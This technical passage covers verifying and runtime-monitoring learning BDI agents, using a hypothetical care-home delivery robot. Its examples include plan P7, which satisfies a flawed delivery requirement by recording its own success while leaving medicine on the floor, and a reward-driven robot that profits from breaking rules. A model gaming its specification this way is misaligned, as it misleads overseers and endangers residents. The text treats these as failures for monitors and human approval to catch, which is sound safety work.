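The definition includes the part of the run before the change because testing the new program from a fresh start can miss failures that occur when an update arrives mid-run. Suppose an update renames the subgoal `serve` to `hand_in` throughout the program. The old and new programs behave identically if the robot starts at the dock. But if the update arrives while the robot is driving to Mrs Weber, its current intention still ends with `!serve(lunch, weber)`, and no plan has that trigger any more. She gets no lunch and the nurse gets no report, which violates R1.

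If every change passes this test, the agent never violates a safety property. Any violation of R2 would happen under a particular program, and the test would have found it when the agent adopted that program. The test protects liveness properties less well. Suppose each new program would take ten minutes to deliver the soup, but the robot replaces its program every nine minutes and starts again. Every change passes the test, but the soup never arrives. Rao and Georgeff's landing scheduler had much the same problem when it recomputed its sequence whenever the wind changed.

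### Why the old proof lapses

The inductive proof of R2 relied on P4 being the only plan that contains the step `enter(R)`, so adding another plan with that step would invalidate the proof. A model checker's result may also no longer hold, because the search covered only the states that the old plans could reach.

Even a new prohibition can lead a robot to violate its specification. Suppose the robot learns to avoid the main corridor at night because its motor wakes people. If that corridor is the only way back to the dock, the robot's battery runs down away from the dock, which violates R3.

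The old proof still helps identify which changes need attention. If a new plan has no step of its own that takes the robot into a bedroom, and the interpreter stays the same, the argument for R2 still holds. A simple text search can check the plan for such a step in a fraction of a second. R3 has no such shortcut, since every plan that moves the robot uses charge. Costantini warns that some properties of learning agents are difficult or even impossible to check fully, whether in advance or again each time the agent learns something.

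### Three new plans for the robot

Suppose Mr Moreau's room has a second door close to Mrs Weber's, and the robot can lower items to the floor. A planner that looks for the fastest deliveries might produce these two plans, which the robot then tries before P1:

```
P6: +!deliver(Item, weber) : not asleep(weber), charge(C), C > 25
      <- load(Item); enter(moreau); go_to_door(weber);
         !serve(Item, weber).

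P7: +!deliver(medicine, R) : charge(C), C > 25
      <- load(medicine); go_to_door(R); put_down(medicine);
         +delivered(medicine, R).
```

P6 takes the robot through Mr Moreau's bedroom whether or not the robot believes he is asleep, so the new program has a run that violates R2. Adding `not asleep(moreau)` to the context would not be enough, because he could fall asleep while the robot is on its way. With a second test at his door, the plan would satisfy R2, but the robot would still carry other people's soup through his bedroom while he was awake.

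Under P7, the robot leaves the medicine outside the door and records it as delivered. The robot enters no bedroom, so R2 holds. R1 requires `delivered`, which the last step of the plan sets. P7 also seems to solve the problem of Mr Moreau's three o'clock tablet. In the morning, though, the tablet is still on the floor, or another resident has swallowed it. P7 satisfies the specification as written but contradicts what everyone in the home expects. The home could rule it out by rewriting R1 so that a delivery counts only when the resident or a nurse confirms it.

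A third plan, P8, might take the robot through the garden room, which is open to everyone. The route avoids the bedrooms, nobody minds it, and returning to the dock uses less than 15 percentage points of charge. A ban on all new behaviour would needlessly exclude this plan, so the home needs a check that stops P6 and P7 but allows P8.

### Verifying the changed program

The most direct check is to verify the whole program again with the new plan included. A model checker would print a counterexample for P6 and accept P8. It would also accept P7, because the fault is in R1.

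The main drawback is how long verification takes. The unsimplified model of the home took almost two hours to search at a million states per second. If the robot handled 40 requests a day and revised its plans after every third one, the checker would run nearly 24 hours a day. The checker could verify new plans together overnight, but then the robot couldn't use them until the next morning.

Checking one plan takes much less work than checking a program. Automatic planners commonly use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its preconditions and effects. As *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains, a plan is valid if its actions lead from the initial state to the goal, and the tool VAL can check this. For P6, the developer could make "not asleep" a precondition of entering a bedroom. VAL would then reject the plan if Mr Moreau is asleep in the model,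 but accept it if he is awake and nothing in the model makes him fall asleep. VAL examines only one sequence of actions from one starting point, so it can miss runs that a model checker would find.

The check is also only as reliable as the PDDL description. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when language models write such descriptions, most have correct syntax, but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent are semantically correct on the Planetarium benchmark. If the same language model writes both the plan and the description, passing the check is weak evidence that the plan is correct.

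### Generating only plans that satisfy the specification

Instead of checking plans afterwards, a developer can derive them from the requirements. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, does this with a logic for reasoning about what agents can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever everyone else does. For the delivery robot, one might write:

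```
⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ ( ¬disturbs U delivered )
```

Here `U` means "until", and `disturbs` means that the robot is entering the room of someone it believes to be asleep. The formula requires a strategy that avoids this until the item has arrived, so P6 would not qualify. The developer would need a second formula to cover the robot's return to the dock.

Léveillé's tool, ATLantis, gives such a formula and a model of the environment to the model checker MCMAS. If MCMAS finds a strategy, ATLantis turns it into an AgentSpeak plan. ATLantis does this before deployment for every combination of things the agent might know, so the agent only has to look up the right plan.

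Léveillé tried ATLantis on a small game in which two agents on a grid of four rows and three columns have to meet at a treasure and mine it together. ATLantis produced 11,025 plans for one agent in just under five minutes. The number is this large because the agent may be uncertain where it and the other agent are. It may believe each of them to be in any of 15 non-empty sets of rows and 7 non-empty sets of columns, which gives 15 × 7 × 15 × 7 plans. A robot that regards each of 20 residents as asleep, awake or unknown would need 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, plans to cover its beliefs about sleep alone. Generating them at the same rate would take about three years. Léveillé acknowledges that the running time is exponential and that the tool's performance on larger systems is untested.

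The plans can also fail if the model of the environment is wrong or incomplete, and they may not work when the same action can have different results. The definition also does not properly account for what the agent does not know. In one of Léveillé's examples, an agent cannot distinguish two states that require different actions. The definition still counts the goal as achievable and accepts either action as a strategy, even though the agent may pick the wrong one.

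In the demonstration, one agent's plan included a move to the right at the edge of the grid, which left the agent where it was. The plan was still valid because its later steps led to the treasure. But these agents select a new plan whenever their beliefs change, and in the demonstration they carried out only the first step of each plan before selecting another. The agents did reach the treasure, but a series of individually valid plans does not guarantee this.

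#### Supervising a program

Another approach starts from everything the agent might do and removes the unacceptable runs. *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) proposed this for a language in the Golog family. One program describes the agent's possible behaviour, with some choices left open, and another describes the acceptable behaviour. If the agent controls all its own actions, it can run the two programs in step and take only the actions that both allow. The program for acceptable behaviour can then stay the same even when the agent's plans change.

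This becomes harder when some events are outside the robot's control. In *Online Agent Supervision in the Situation Calculus*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance study agents that learn about their surroundings as they act. A supervisor must block any action that could lead to a forbidden event the agent can't control. They prove that exactly one supervisor always exists that enforces the specification while leaving the agent as much freedom as possible.

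Their main example is abstract but translates easily to the care home. Mr Moreau is napping in either the library or the day room, and the robot could reach Mrs Weber through either. Driving past him might wake him, and the robot can't control whether it does. If the robot knew which room he was in, the supervisor would allow the route through the other. The 2012 method produces a separate supervisor for each possibility, which does not help a robot that doesn't know where he is. The newer supervisor allows neither route until the robot has found out.

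To use this method, someone has to write the acceptable behaviour as a program and mark which actions the robot controls. The guarantee also assumes that the agent takes only actions from which it can complete its program. In the general case, the supervisor may be too complicated to write as a finite program. The result is a theorem about an ideal supervisor, not a test on a robot. P7 would also pass again if the specification program repeated the mistake in R1.

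#### The restraining bolt

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) considers a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions bring more numerical reward. The "bolt" is a separate component that gives extra reward when the agent's run satisfies a formula in temporal logic.

In one of their examples, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The bolt rewards it for giving each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and for serving no alcohol to minors. The robot has no information about the guests' ages or what they have already received. The bolt has this information, but passes on only the robot's progress towards satisfying each formula. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this is enough for the robot to learn the best behaviour for the combined rewards, without anyone describing how the robot's data relate to the bolt's.

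But the behaviour that earns the most combined reward may still break the rules. Suppose the delivery robot can make two deliveries through Mr Moreau's bedroom in the time it takes to make one by the corridor. If each delivery earns 10 points and the bolt adds 4 for letting him sleep, the robot earns 14 points by the corridor and 20 through the bedroom. A larger bonus would fix this example, but the paper treats how to scale the rewards as out of scope. The robot also has to try the bedroom at least once to learn that going there loses it points. So De Giacomo and colleagues claim only that the agent conforms "as much as possible".

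Costantini calls the method very promising, but suspects it may not be enough if the context or the agent's role changes unexpectedly. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) describes a stricter method. At each step, a supervisor determines which actions are allowed based on what the agent has done so far, and the agent chooses only among those. A robot under such a supervisor would never try the bedroom, as long as the supervisor's rules were correct.

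### Plans written by language models

Language models can write plans for requests that no programmer foresaw, but these plans come with no guarantee. In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) built a BDI agent that can start with an empty plan library. When no stored plan fits a question, a language model writes one with general slots, such as "numerator" and "denominator", so the agent can reuse it for similar questions. By default, the model reviews the library after every three intentions and keeps, rewrites or removes plans, and new agents can inherit the revised library.

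Lawton and colleagues tested the agent, using the small model Qwen3-8B, on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, reading files and arithmetic. With up to three attempts per question, it answered seven correctly (13.2 per cent). With a single attempt, it answered five (9.4 per cent), whether it had 52 inherited plans or none. These numbers are too small to show whether the inherited plans help. People score about 95 per cent. Lawton and colleagues attribute the agent's low scores mainly to unreliable web searches and its poor choice of tools.

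For the care home, the way this agent checks its own steps is more worrying than its score. Each step of a plan has a condition that should hold afterwards, and about 90 per cent of these conditions only require a belief with a certain name to exist. When asked how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon, the agent without inherited plans looked up the speed of light instead of his running pace. A test for the existence of a belief called `denominator` can't detect that mistake. The same weakness lets P7 pass its check by creating the belief `delivered` itself. Lawton and colleagues plan to add consistency checks before the agent commits to an intention, as well as points at which a person must give approval, but have not built either yet.

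A larger study, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), tested language models' plans against exact rules. The researchers wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, each based on a PDDL description that the models never saw. One group of tasks involved assigning hospital patients to suitable beds when some beds were dirty or blocked. Four models attempted every task using six ways of prompting for a complete plan and three designs for an agent that acts step by step, for a total of 1,800 attempts.

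The best combination solved 77.5 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance, but no agent that acted step by step solved more than 40 per cent. A step-by-step agent could always have written the whole plan first and then carried it out, so the tasks don't explain the gap. The agents looked up the current state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Having the same model criticise each proposed action did not help.

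Depending on the prompting method, 46 to 64 per cent of the complete plans contained an action whose preconditions were false at that point. Plans that contained only allowed actions but did not reach the goal were much rarer, at 2.5 to 9 per cent. An automatic validator could therefore catch most of the bad plans if it had a correct description of the actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend such a validator and think the model should not decide whether to use it.

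Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9 per cent). They declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. The delivery robot faces an impossible task at three in the morning, when R2 leaves it no way to hand Mr Moreau his tablet. The robot should report that no acceptable plan exists, but a system like those tested would probably write a plan anyway, and that plan might closely resemble P7.

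These numbers probably overstate the errors of current models. The study used two versions of GPT-4o and two of Gemini 2.0, chosen because they were not trained in long reasoning. It ran each combination only once per task, and none of the systems was a BDI agent.

### Asking the user

P7 passes every formal check based on the current requirements, so a person has to stop it. Costantini requires agents to tell their users when interaction with the environment leads them to identify new objectives. Her reason, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that an agent that keeps learning may develop objectives, or new plans for existing ones, that conflict with the ethical principles its designer believed it had, and that might even violate basic human rights.

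A BDI agent can meet this requirement fairly easily because its goals are explicit. The robot could keep a list of the kinds of goal in its original program and report any goal of another kind. A request to bring Mr Moreau soup creates a new goal of a listed kind, so the robot would not report it to the nurse. It would report the goal of waking him, because that kind of goal is not on the list.

Taken literally, though, the duty covers only objectives, and P6 and P7 are new plans for the old objective of delivering things. Russell's concern includes such plans, so the robot should report them as well. It should also wait for an answer, because otherwise it might have woken Mr Moreau before the nurse reads the message. (Costantini has a separate rule for dropping unapproved goals that the agent has already adopted.)

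Waiting for approval delays the robot and takes up the nurses' time. Lawton and colleagues' agent ended its first run with 52 plans after 53 questions. At that rate, a robot with 40 requests a day would ask for approval about 39 times, and the nurses would probably soon stop reading the messages. The home could reduce the number of messages by rejecting plans that fail verification before anyone sees them, and by approving whole classes of plan at once, such as all routes through rooms open to everyone. That would deal with P6 and P8 without asking the nurses each time, so they could give more attention to plans like P7.

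The wording of the question also matters. A busy nurse will probably agree if the robot just asks whether it may use a faster plan for delivering medicine, but if it lists the steps of P7, she can see that it intends to leave tablets on the floor.

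## What can be detected or prevented while an agent runs

Suppose the nurse is in a hurry and approves P7 without reading its steps, or a bed sensor breaks a month after the home has verified the plans. It is too late to check in advance, but a monitor can still compare what the robot does with what it should do. Runtime verification generates such monitors from formal properties. It examines only the current run, so it avoids state explosion and works even when nobody can see the agent's program, but it gives no information about future runs.

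### Satisfied, violated or not yet known

R1 to R3 are statements about runs that go on forever, but a monitor has only ever seen the beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), therefore give it three possible answers. (LTL, or linear temporal logic, is the logic of "always" and "eventually" for single runs.)

- **Satisfied:** every possible continuation of the run so far satisfies the formula.
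- **Violated:** no continuation satisfies it.
- **Not yet known:** some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

One of their examples is the rule that a program must not start a thread, a parallel strand of computation, before it has finished initialising. The rule is permanently satisfied if the program finishes initialising first, and permanently violated if a thread starts first. Until one of these happens, the answer is "not yet known".

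On a bad day, the delivery robot's monitor might give these answers:

| Time | Event | R3 | R1 | R1 with a 30-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:10 | The robot accepts a request for Mrs Weber's lunch. | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| 12:15 | A laundry trolley blocks the corridor. | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| 12:40 | Thirty minutes have passed without a delivery or a report. | not yet known | not yet known | violated |
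| 15:50 | The charge falls to 9 per cent in the corridor. | violated | not yet known | violated |
| 16:05 | Someone moves the trolley, and the robot delivers the lunch. | violated | not yet known | violated |

If the robot is away from the dock with 9 per cent charge, it has violated R3, and nothing it does afterwards can undo that. The monitor can never report that R3 is satisfied, because the battery could still run down later.

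R1 remains open even after the lunch arrives. From any point, the robot could go on to serve every request, or it could accept one more and never deal with it. No finite run can therefore show that R1 is satisfied or violated, and its monitor always gives the same answer. This is a common problem. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 formulas from a collection of real specifications, and 43 of the monitors could never answer anything but "not yet known". (The paper gives the number as 44 in another place.)

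The deadline changes the formula to:

```
□( accepted(Q) → ◇≤30 min ( delivered(Q) ∨ reported(Q) ) )
```

This is a safety property, so the monitor can report a violation at 12:40. Bauer and colleagues extend their method to a logic with clocks, which lets a monitor check a deadline that AJPF cannot express.

To build a monitor, the method translates both the formula and its negation into automata, which are networks of states connected by events, and marks each state from which an infinite run that the automaton accepts is still possible. As the agent runs, the monitor follows its events through both automata. If the run can no longer be in any marked state of the formula's automaton, the monitor reports "violated". If this happens in the negation's automaton, it reports "satisfied". The monitor's size can in theory be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but for the 54 formulas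 whose monitors could reach an answer, the number of states was about the same as the formula's length.

Such a monitor reports a violation as soon as no continuation could satisfy the formula, but it considers all continuations, even physically impossible ones. With 11 per cent charge in a blocked corridor, the robot will almost certainly violate R3, but the monitor still returns "not yet known" because the formula does not rule out the charge jumping back to 60 per cent. An earlier warning would require a second formula or a model of the battery.

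### Stopping a program

The alarms at 12:40 and 15:50 did not get Mrs Weber her lunch any sooner. Whether detection is enough depends on what the agent can still repair. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) distinguishes violations an agent can recover from, for instance by gathering missing evidence, from those it can't, such as sending an email. A nurse can apologise for a late lunch and bring a replacement, but if another resident swallows the tablet that P7 left on the floor, the monitor's report comes too late to prevent it.

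To prevent a violation, a monitor has to act before it happens. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied the simplest way of doing this, which is to watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. He identifies three limits:

- The monitor sees only one run. It can't enforce a policy that compares runs, such as that nobody can infer a resident's illness from the robot's route. That depends on where the robot would have gone if the resident had been well.
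- It doesn't know the future. It must stop a run that is unacceptable now, even if the program would have put things right later.
- It must reject an unacceptable run after a finite number of steps.

Schneider shows that a policy within these limits must be a safety property. R2 is one, and its monitor needs only two states per resident. In the first state, the monitor allows `enter(R)`. When the program adds the belief `asleep(R)`, the monitor moves to the second state, where it halts the robot if the robot attempts `enter(R)`. When the belief is removed, the monitor returns to the first state. The monitor would stop P6 at Mr Moreau's door whenever the robot believed he was asleep, but the robot would then stay there, still carrying Mrs Weber's soup, until someone restarted it.

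A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a policy that no user may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. Time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program, so a user can still wait too long. R1 with a deadline has the same problem, because halting the robot after 29 minutes leaves the lunch undelivered after 30. If the deadline counted program steps instead of minutes, halting would enforce it, since no more steps would follow, but Mrs Weber still wouldn't get her lunch.

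R3 has a similar problem because a halted robot still uses a little power. If the monitor cuts the motors at 10 per cent in the corridor, the charge will eventually fall to 9 per cent. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's account by distinguishing actions that a monitor can block from events that it can only observe. Here, the monitor can block the robot from entering a room, but it can only observe the passage of time and the loss of charge.

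### Inserting and suppressing actions

A monitor can enforce more properties if it can do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), consider monitors that can also suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf. They call these monitors edit automata and require them to be sound and transparent. Soundness means that the resulting run always satisfies the property. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already satisfied the property, which prevents it from replacing every run with a harmless one.

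Ligatti and colleagues show how to build an edit automaton that enforces any reasonable property in a class they call infinite renewal properties. This class contains every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. But their model assumes the monitor can control every event, so Schneider's point about clocks still applies.

For the robot, inserting an action is most useful for enforcing the deadline. If the lunch is still outstanding just before 12:40, the monitor can send the nurse a deferral notice, and the robot meets the requirement as long as the message gets through. The monitor could do the same for R1, which has no deadline, but it would no longer be transparent, because when it sends the notice it cannot determine whether the robot would have satisfied R1 anyway, for example by delivering the lunch after three hours.

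Suppressing an action can cause trouble in a physical machine. Suppose the monitor blocks the robot from entering Mrs Weber's room because she has fallen asleep. If the program receives no signal that the action was blocked, it continues to its next step, `hand_over`, and the robot holds out a tray of soup in the empty corridor. Ligatti and colleagues take the sequence of actions that the program attempts as given, so their proofs do not cover this case. The monitor would need to report the blocked action as a failure so that the interpreter could choose another plan.

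### Trace expressions

Davide Ancona, Angelo Ferrando and Viviana Mascardi developed a notation for monitoring agents from outside. A trace is a sequence of events, and a trace expression describes the set of traces that an agent may produce. *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* (2019) describes the basic operators, which include the empty trace ε, single events and the shuffle, written `|`, which interleaves two traces in any order. With `·` for "followed by" and `∨` for "or", the robot's requests could look like this:

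```
Jobs = ε ∨ accepted · ( (delivered ∨ reported) | Jobs )
```

`Jobs` means that either nothing more happens, or the robot accepts a request and later delivers or reports it, possibly with other jobs in between. Because `Jobs` appears in its own definition, one short expression covers any number of requests.

The monitor stores the current expression. When an event occurs, it looks for a transition that allows the event and replaces the expression with whatever may still follow:

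```
event        expression afterwards
(start)      Jobs
accepted     (delivered ∨ reported) | Jobs
accepted     (delivered ∨ reported) | (delivered ∨ reported) | Jobs
delivered    (delivered ∨ reported) | Jobs
reported     Jobs
delivered    no transition, so the monitor reports a violation
```

The last delivery is a violation because no request was open. To detect this, the monitor must count the open requests, and no machine with a fixed number of states can count an unlimited number of them. Trace expressions can therefore describe some requirements that LTL cannot. This expression doesn't check that the robot delivered the right item to the right person, which would need events with parameters.

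Costantini adds that a system may stop successfully only if its current expression contains the empty trace. If the nurses switch the robot off at night while a lunch is still due, the monitor can report that the job is unfinished. A finite run can violate this version of R1, and nobody has to choose a time limit.

Costantini also describes a Prolog implementation for building these monitors and reports that, in most experiments, checking time grew in proportion to the length of the trace. Monitoring is harder when the monitor misses events, a problem the group has approached with probabilistic trace expressions. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) continues that work.

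### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A monitor can also check whether the environment meets the assumptions behind the proofs. The home's proofs assume that no obstacle blocks a corridor for more than ten minutes, that the nurses send at most 40 requests a day, and that the way back to the dock uses at most 15 percentage points of charge. A monitor can count the requests, time the obstacles the robot meets, and compare the charge used since the robot turned back with the distance left. If the robot has used 12 of the 15 points when it is halfway back, a nurse can fetch it before it violates R3.

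The assumption that bed sensors report every change within a minute is harder to monitor, because the monitor can observe whether residents are asleep only through those same sensors. The home could make every sensor send a signal once a minute even if nothing has changed, so that a missing signal shows that a sensor is dead. This would not catch a sensor stuck at "asleep", but the monitor could alert a nurse to check on anyone whose sensor has shown "asleep" for 16 hours.

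Barke and Murali similarly argue that an agent's observations stop counting as evidence after a time. In their example, an agent looks up a user's availability early in a conversation and has to check again before booking a meeting much later in the conversation. The delivery robot could follow the same rule at a bedroom door and enter only if the sensor has sent a signal within the last minute.

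The home should monitor the assumption that the sensors always work separately from the requirement that the robot never enters the room of a sleeping resident. If a monitor checked only the combined formula "if the assumption holds, the requirement holds", it would permanently report "satisfied" as soon as it detected a sensor failure, because an implication with a false premise is true. When an assumption fails, the robot hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but the proof no longer applies to its behaviour. Until someone repairs the sensor, the robot could leave meals for that room with a nurse.

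### Inside or outside the agent

Costantini builds her checks into the agent instead, using metarules and A-ILTL constraints. The main advantage of these checks is access to the agent's goals and plans. An outside monitor that observes only the robot's movements can't check R2, because R2 depends on what the robot believes. The program could send the monitor every change in its belief base, but the monitor would then depend on the program to report those changes correctly.

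An internal check is less independent of the agent's faults than an external monitor. If the interpreter hangs, the check hangs too. An internal check might also accept P7's own record of a delivery when the medicine never arrived. An external monitor that waits for a nurse to scan the medicine at the bedside would detect the failure. Schneider requires that the program be unable to corrupt the monitor or interfere with its decisions, which is easier to ensure if the monitor runs on separate hardware.

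The monitor can also be placed inside the program and still be protected. Schneider describes two prototypes, one for Intel processors and one for Java, that insert the monitor into a program's compiled code before it runs. The monitor stores its state in variables that only the inserted code can access. Inserting the monitor this way reduces overhead, but people then have to trust the tool that inserts it.

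The computation a monitor needs depends mostly on how often it has to act. Checking after every instruction can add a lot of it, so Schneider suggests skipping events that would leave the monitor's state unchanged. The monitor for R2 could then ignore every wheel movement in the corridor. Costantini's internal checks run at a frequency that the designer chooses, and the agent suspends its other activities during each check. She warns that an agent may briefly violate a condition between two checks. A robot that spends two minutes in a bedroom could go unnoticed if the checks are five minutes apart. She suggests checking more often or setting a more cautious threshold, such as an alarm for R3 at 15 per cent instead of 10.

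For the care home, it is probably best to check R2 inside the agent, where the beliefs are, and R3 outside it, with a separate circuit that can read the battery even if the program has crashed.

### Deciding what to monitor

Software can generate a monitor from a formula, but a person usually has to supply the formula, which is the bottleneck Rozier described. The collection that Bauer and colleagues used gives some idea of how serious this bottleneck is. They started with 108 formulas labelled as LTL, but 11 were incomplete or in a different logic. Removing these and the formulas that could never produce an answer left 54, or half. The people who wrote the formulas may not have intended them for monitoring, so this figure probably overstates the difficulty.

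Even a well-formed formula can miss behaviour it is supposed to describe. Schneider gives the example of a policy that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in its code, and the policy works only if its author has found them all. Similarly, a monitor for R2 that checks for the step `enter(R)` will miss a robot that enters by `go_to(R)`, as P1 originally did.

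Barke and Murali's essay, published this month, describes the current state of the problem for agents, including those driven by language models. They want to treat an agent as a program whose parts are scattered across prompts, tools, memories and policies, and to check it before, during and after each run. In one example, an agent tries to refund an item that the customer has not sent back. A monitor keeps a list of facts established so far, and blocks the refund because the list does not include confirmation of the return. The agent then makes a new plan and asks for that confirmation.

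They say that many of these ideas are well established but that three assumptions of conventional software verification may fail:

- The program may not stay fixed, because an agent can revise its own plans, memory and instructions.
- A term in the specification may have no exact test. Whether food is "rotten", for example, may depend on the judgement of a fallible model.
- The same run may correspond to several event logs, and monitors reading them may disagree. If one log records that the delivery robot has entered when its front wheels cross the threshold, and another when the whole robot is inside, Mrs Weber could fall asleep between the two. Only the second log would then show a violation of R2.

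A logic-based agent avoids some of this. Barke and Murali consider requirements about an agent's beliefs less explored, and they describe some as speculative, including the rule that an agent should drop a belief once it has seen evidence against it. For a BDI agent, such a rule can refer directly to the belief base, but someone still has to define what counts as evidence against a belief.

People can still leave things out of a specification written in logic. Barke and Murali describe an agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a reply. A monitor that checks only reading and replying would miss the leak. They suggest instead allowing the agent to do only what the specification explicitly permits. If the home permitted only the kinds of step in P1 to P5, the monitor would block P7 at `put_down`, but P8 could still take the robot through the garden room. The monitor would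 also block any useful new action until someone added it to the list of permitted actions.

The essay is a research agenda and reports no experiments. To address the bottleneck, it proposes learning candidate requirements from successful runs, failures, documentation and human feedback, and having people review them before use. For instance, if Mr Moreau's deferral notices repeatedly go unread at three in the morning, a requirement learned from the logs might be that someone acknowledge each notice within ten minutes. The home would still have to decide who should be responsible for this at night.

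## Agents that check and correct their own behaviour

Costantini builds two kinds of checks into the agent, where they can access its goals and plans. Metarules, which are rules about the agent's own rules, goals or actions, allow or block a single action when the agent attempts it. Constraints in a temporal logic called A-ILTL cover the agent's behaviour over minutes, hours or days, and can trigger repairs.

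### Rules about actions

An ordinary rule can't refer to a statement such as `enter(moreau)`, because its variables can only stand for objects, such as Mr Moreau or his room. Costantini solves this by giving each statement a name. She adds a new constant for every symbol in the language, marked with a prime, so `enter'` names `enter` and `moreau'` names `moreau`. The name of the whole statement is then `enter'(moreau')`, which a rule can handle like any other object. She writes ↑A for the name of any statement A.

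Two special predicates apply to these names. Rules for `solve(↑A)` state when the agent may do A, and rules for `solve_not(↑A)` state when it must not. Both kinds of rule can depend on the agent's current context and role. In Costantini's example of an encounter with a suspected criminal, a video game player may shoot unless small children are watching. In real life, a citizen may shout or call the police, and a police officer may make an arrest.

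A single metarule can keep the delivery robot out of sleeping residents' rooms:

```
solve_not(enter'(R')) :- names(R', R), asleep(R).
```

Here R' stands for a name such as `moreau'`, and `names` looks up the resident it belongs to. When a plan reaches the step `enter(moreau)`, the following happens:

1. The interpreter pauses the plan and forms the name `enter'(moreau')`.
2. It looks for metarules that match this name. Control has now moved from the object level, where the robot reasons about residents and rooms, to the metalevel, where it reasons about its own actions. Costantini calls this upward reflection.
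3. It finds the rule above and checks whether the belief base contains `asleep(moreau)`.
4. If it does, the interpreter cancels the entry. Otherwise the entry goes ahead. In both cases control returns to the object level, which is downward reflection.

Unlike the test in P4, the metarule applies to every plan with the step `enter`, so it stops P6 from taking the robot past Mr Moreau's bed while the robot believes he is asleep, even if the programmer wrote the rule before P6 existed. It also runs when the robot attempts the step, so the robot does not rely on an outdated test if `battery_low` arrives between P4's test and the entry. The context could still change during the check if the metalevel reasoning took a long time. In *Reflection and Introspection for Humanized Intelligent Agents*, Costantini, Dyoub and Pitoni suggest confirming after a check that the context has not changed.

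The rule does not affect P7, which leaves medicine on the floor without attempting `enter`. Implementers also have to decide what happens after a cancelled step. In Costantini's account, control passes to the "subsequent goals/actions". If that means the next step of the plan, the robot would try to hand over the soup in the corridor. It would be better to treat the cancelled step as a failure, as Prolog does with a condition it can't prove, so that the robot can choose another plan and send a deferral notice.

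The home might want to use the context to make an exception for Mr Moreau's three o'clock tablet:

```
solve_not(enter'(R')) :-
    not present_context(urgent_medicine),
    names(R', R), asleep(R).
```

This stops the metarule from blocking the robot's entry, but the robot still won't enter, because P4 also requires that the resident is not asleep. A metarule can't cause an action, only prevent one. The home would also have to change P4 and R2, which currently has no exceptions.

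### Permission and command in the axioms

At least, that is how Costantini describes metarules in words. A step can succeed only if `solve` succeeds, where a `solve` rule exists for it, and `solve_not` does not. Her formal semantics is supposed to express the same thing. A semantics assigns to each program the sets of statements that can be true together, and she accepts only sets that satisfy two axioms:

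```
 A ← solve(↑A)
¬A ← solve_not(↑A)
```

The second axiom agrees with the text, but the first is reversed. "A only if `solve(↑A)`" means that A is false whenever `solve(↑A)` is false, whereas the printed axiom means that A is true whenever `solve(↑A)` is true.

Suppose the home writes a `solve` rule that permits entry if the resident is awake. Mrs Weber is awake, so `solve(enter'(weber'))` is true. The printed axiom then requires `enter(weber)` to be true too, even though nobody has sent the robot there. When she falls asleep, `solve` becomes false and the axiom no longer restricts anything.

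Costantini and colleagues print the first axiom in the opposite direction, as ¬A ← ¬solve(↑A). This matches "only if", but they apply it to every ordinary statement in the program. Most statements, including `at(dock)`, have no `solve` rule, so `solve` is false for them and the axiom makes them false too.

| | Rule as described in words | Axiom printed by Costantini | Axiom printed by Costantini and colleagues |
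|---|---|---|---|
| A `solve` rule for A succeeds | A may happen | A must happen | A may happen |
| A `solve` rule for A exists but fails | A can't happen | no restriction | A can't happen |
| No `solve` rule for A exists | no restriction | no restriction | A can't happen |

An easy repair is to keep the version by Costantini and colleagues but apply it only to statements that have a `solve` rule. The printed axiom may be just a slip, and a programmer who follows the description in words will build the right agent, but a proof that starts from the printed axioms would be about a different one.

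### Always, eventually and never, with times

Metarules look at one action at a time, so they can't enforce a requirement such as R1 with a deadline of 30 minutes. For this, Costantini uses A-ILTL, which stands for Agent-Oriented Interval Linear Temporal Logic. It adds a first state m and a last state n to the usual temporal operators. The main ones, as Costantini defined them in 2012, are:

| Symbol | Written in a program | True if |
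|---|---|---|
| F with m, n | `EVENTUALLY(m,n) φ` | φ holds in at least one state from m to n |
| G with m, n | `ALWAYS(m,n) φ` | φ holds in every state from m to n |
| N with m, n | `NEVER(m,n) φ` | φ holds in no state from m to n |
| G with ⟨m, n⟩ | `ALWAYS_S(m,n) φ` | φ holds in every state from m to n, in none before m, and not in the state after n |
| N with b, m | `NEVER_B(m) φ` | φ holds in no state before m |
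| N with a, m | `NEVER_A(m) φ` | φ holds in no state after m |

If the programmer leaves out the interval, the operators have their ordinary meaning. Each state consists of the agent's history and its program at that stage, and φ holds in a state if the program entails φ. A constraint can therefore mention goals and plans as well as battery readings, and it still applies after the program has changed.

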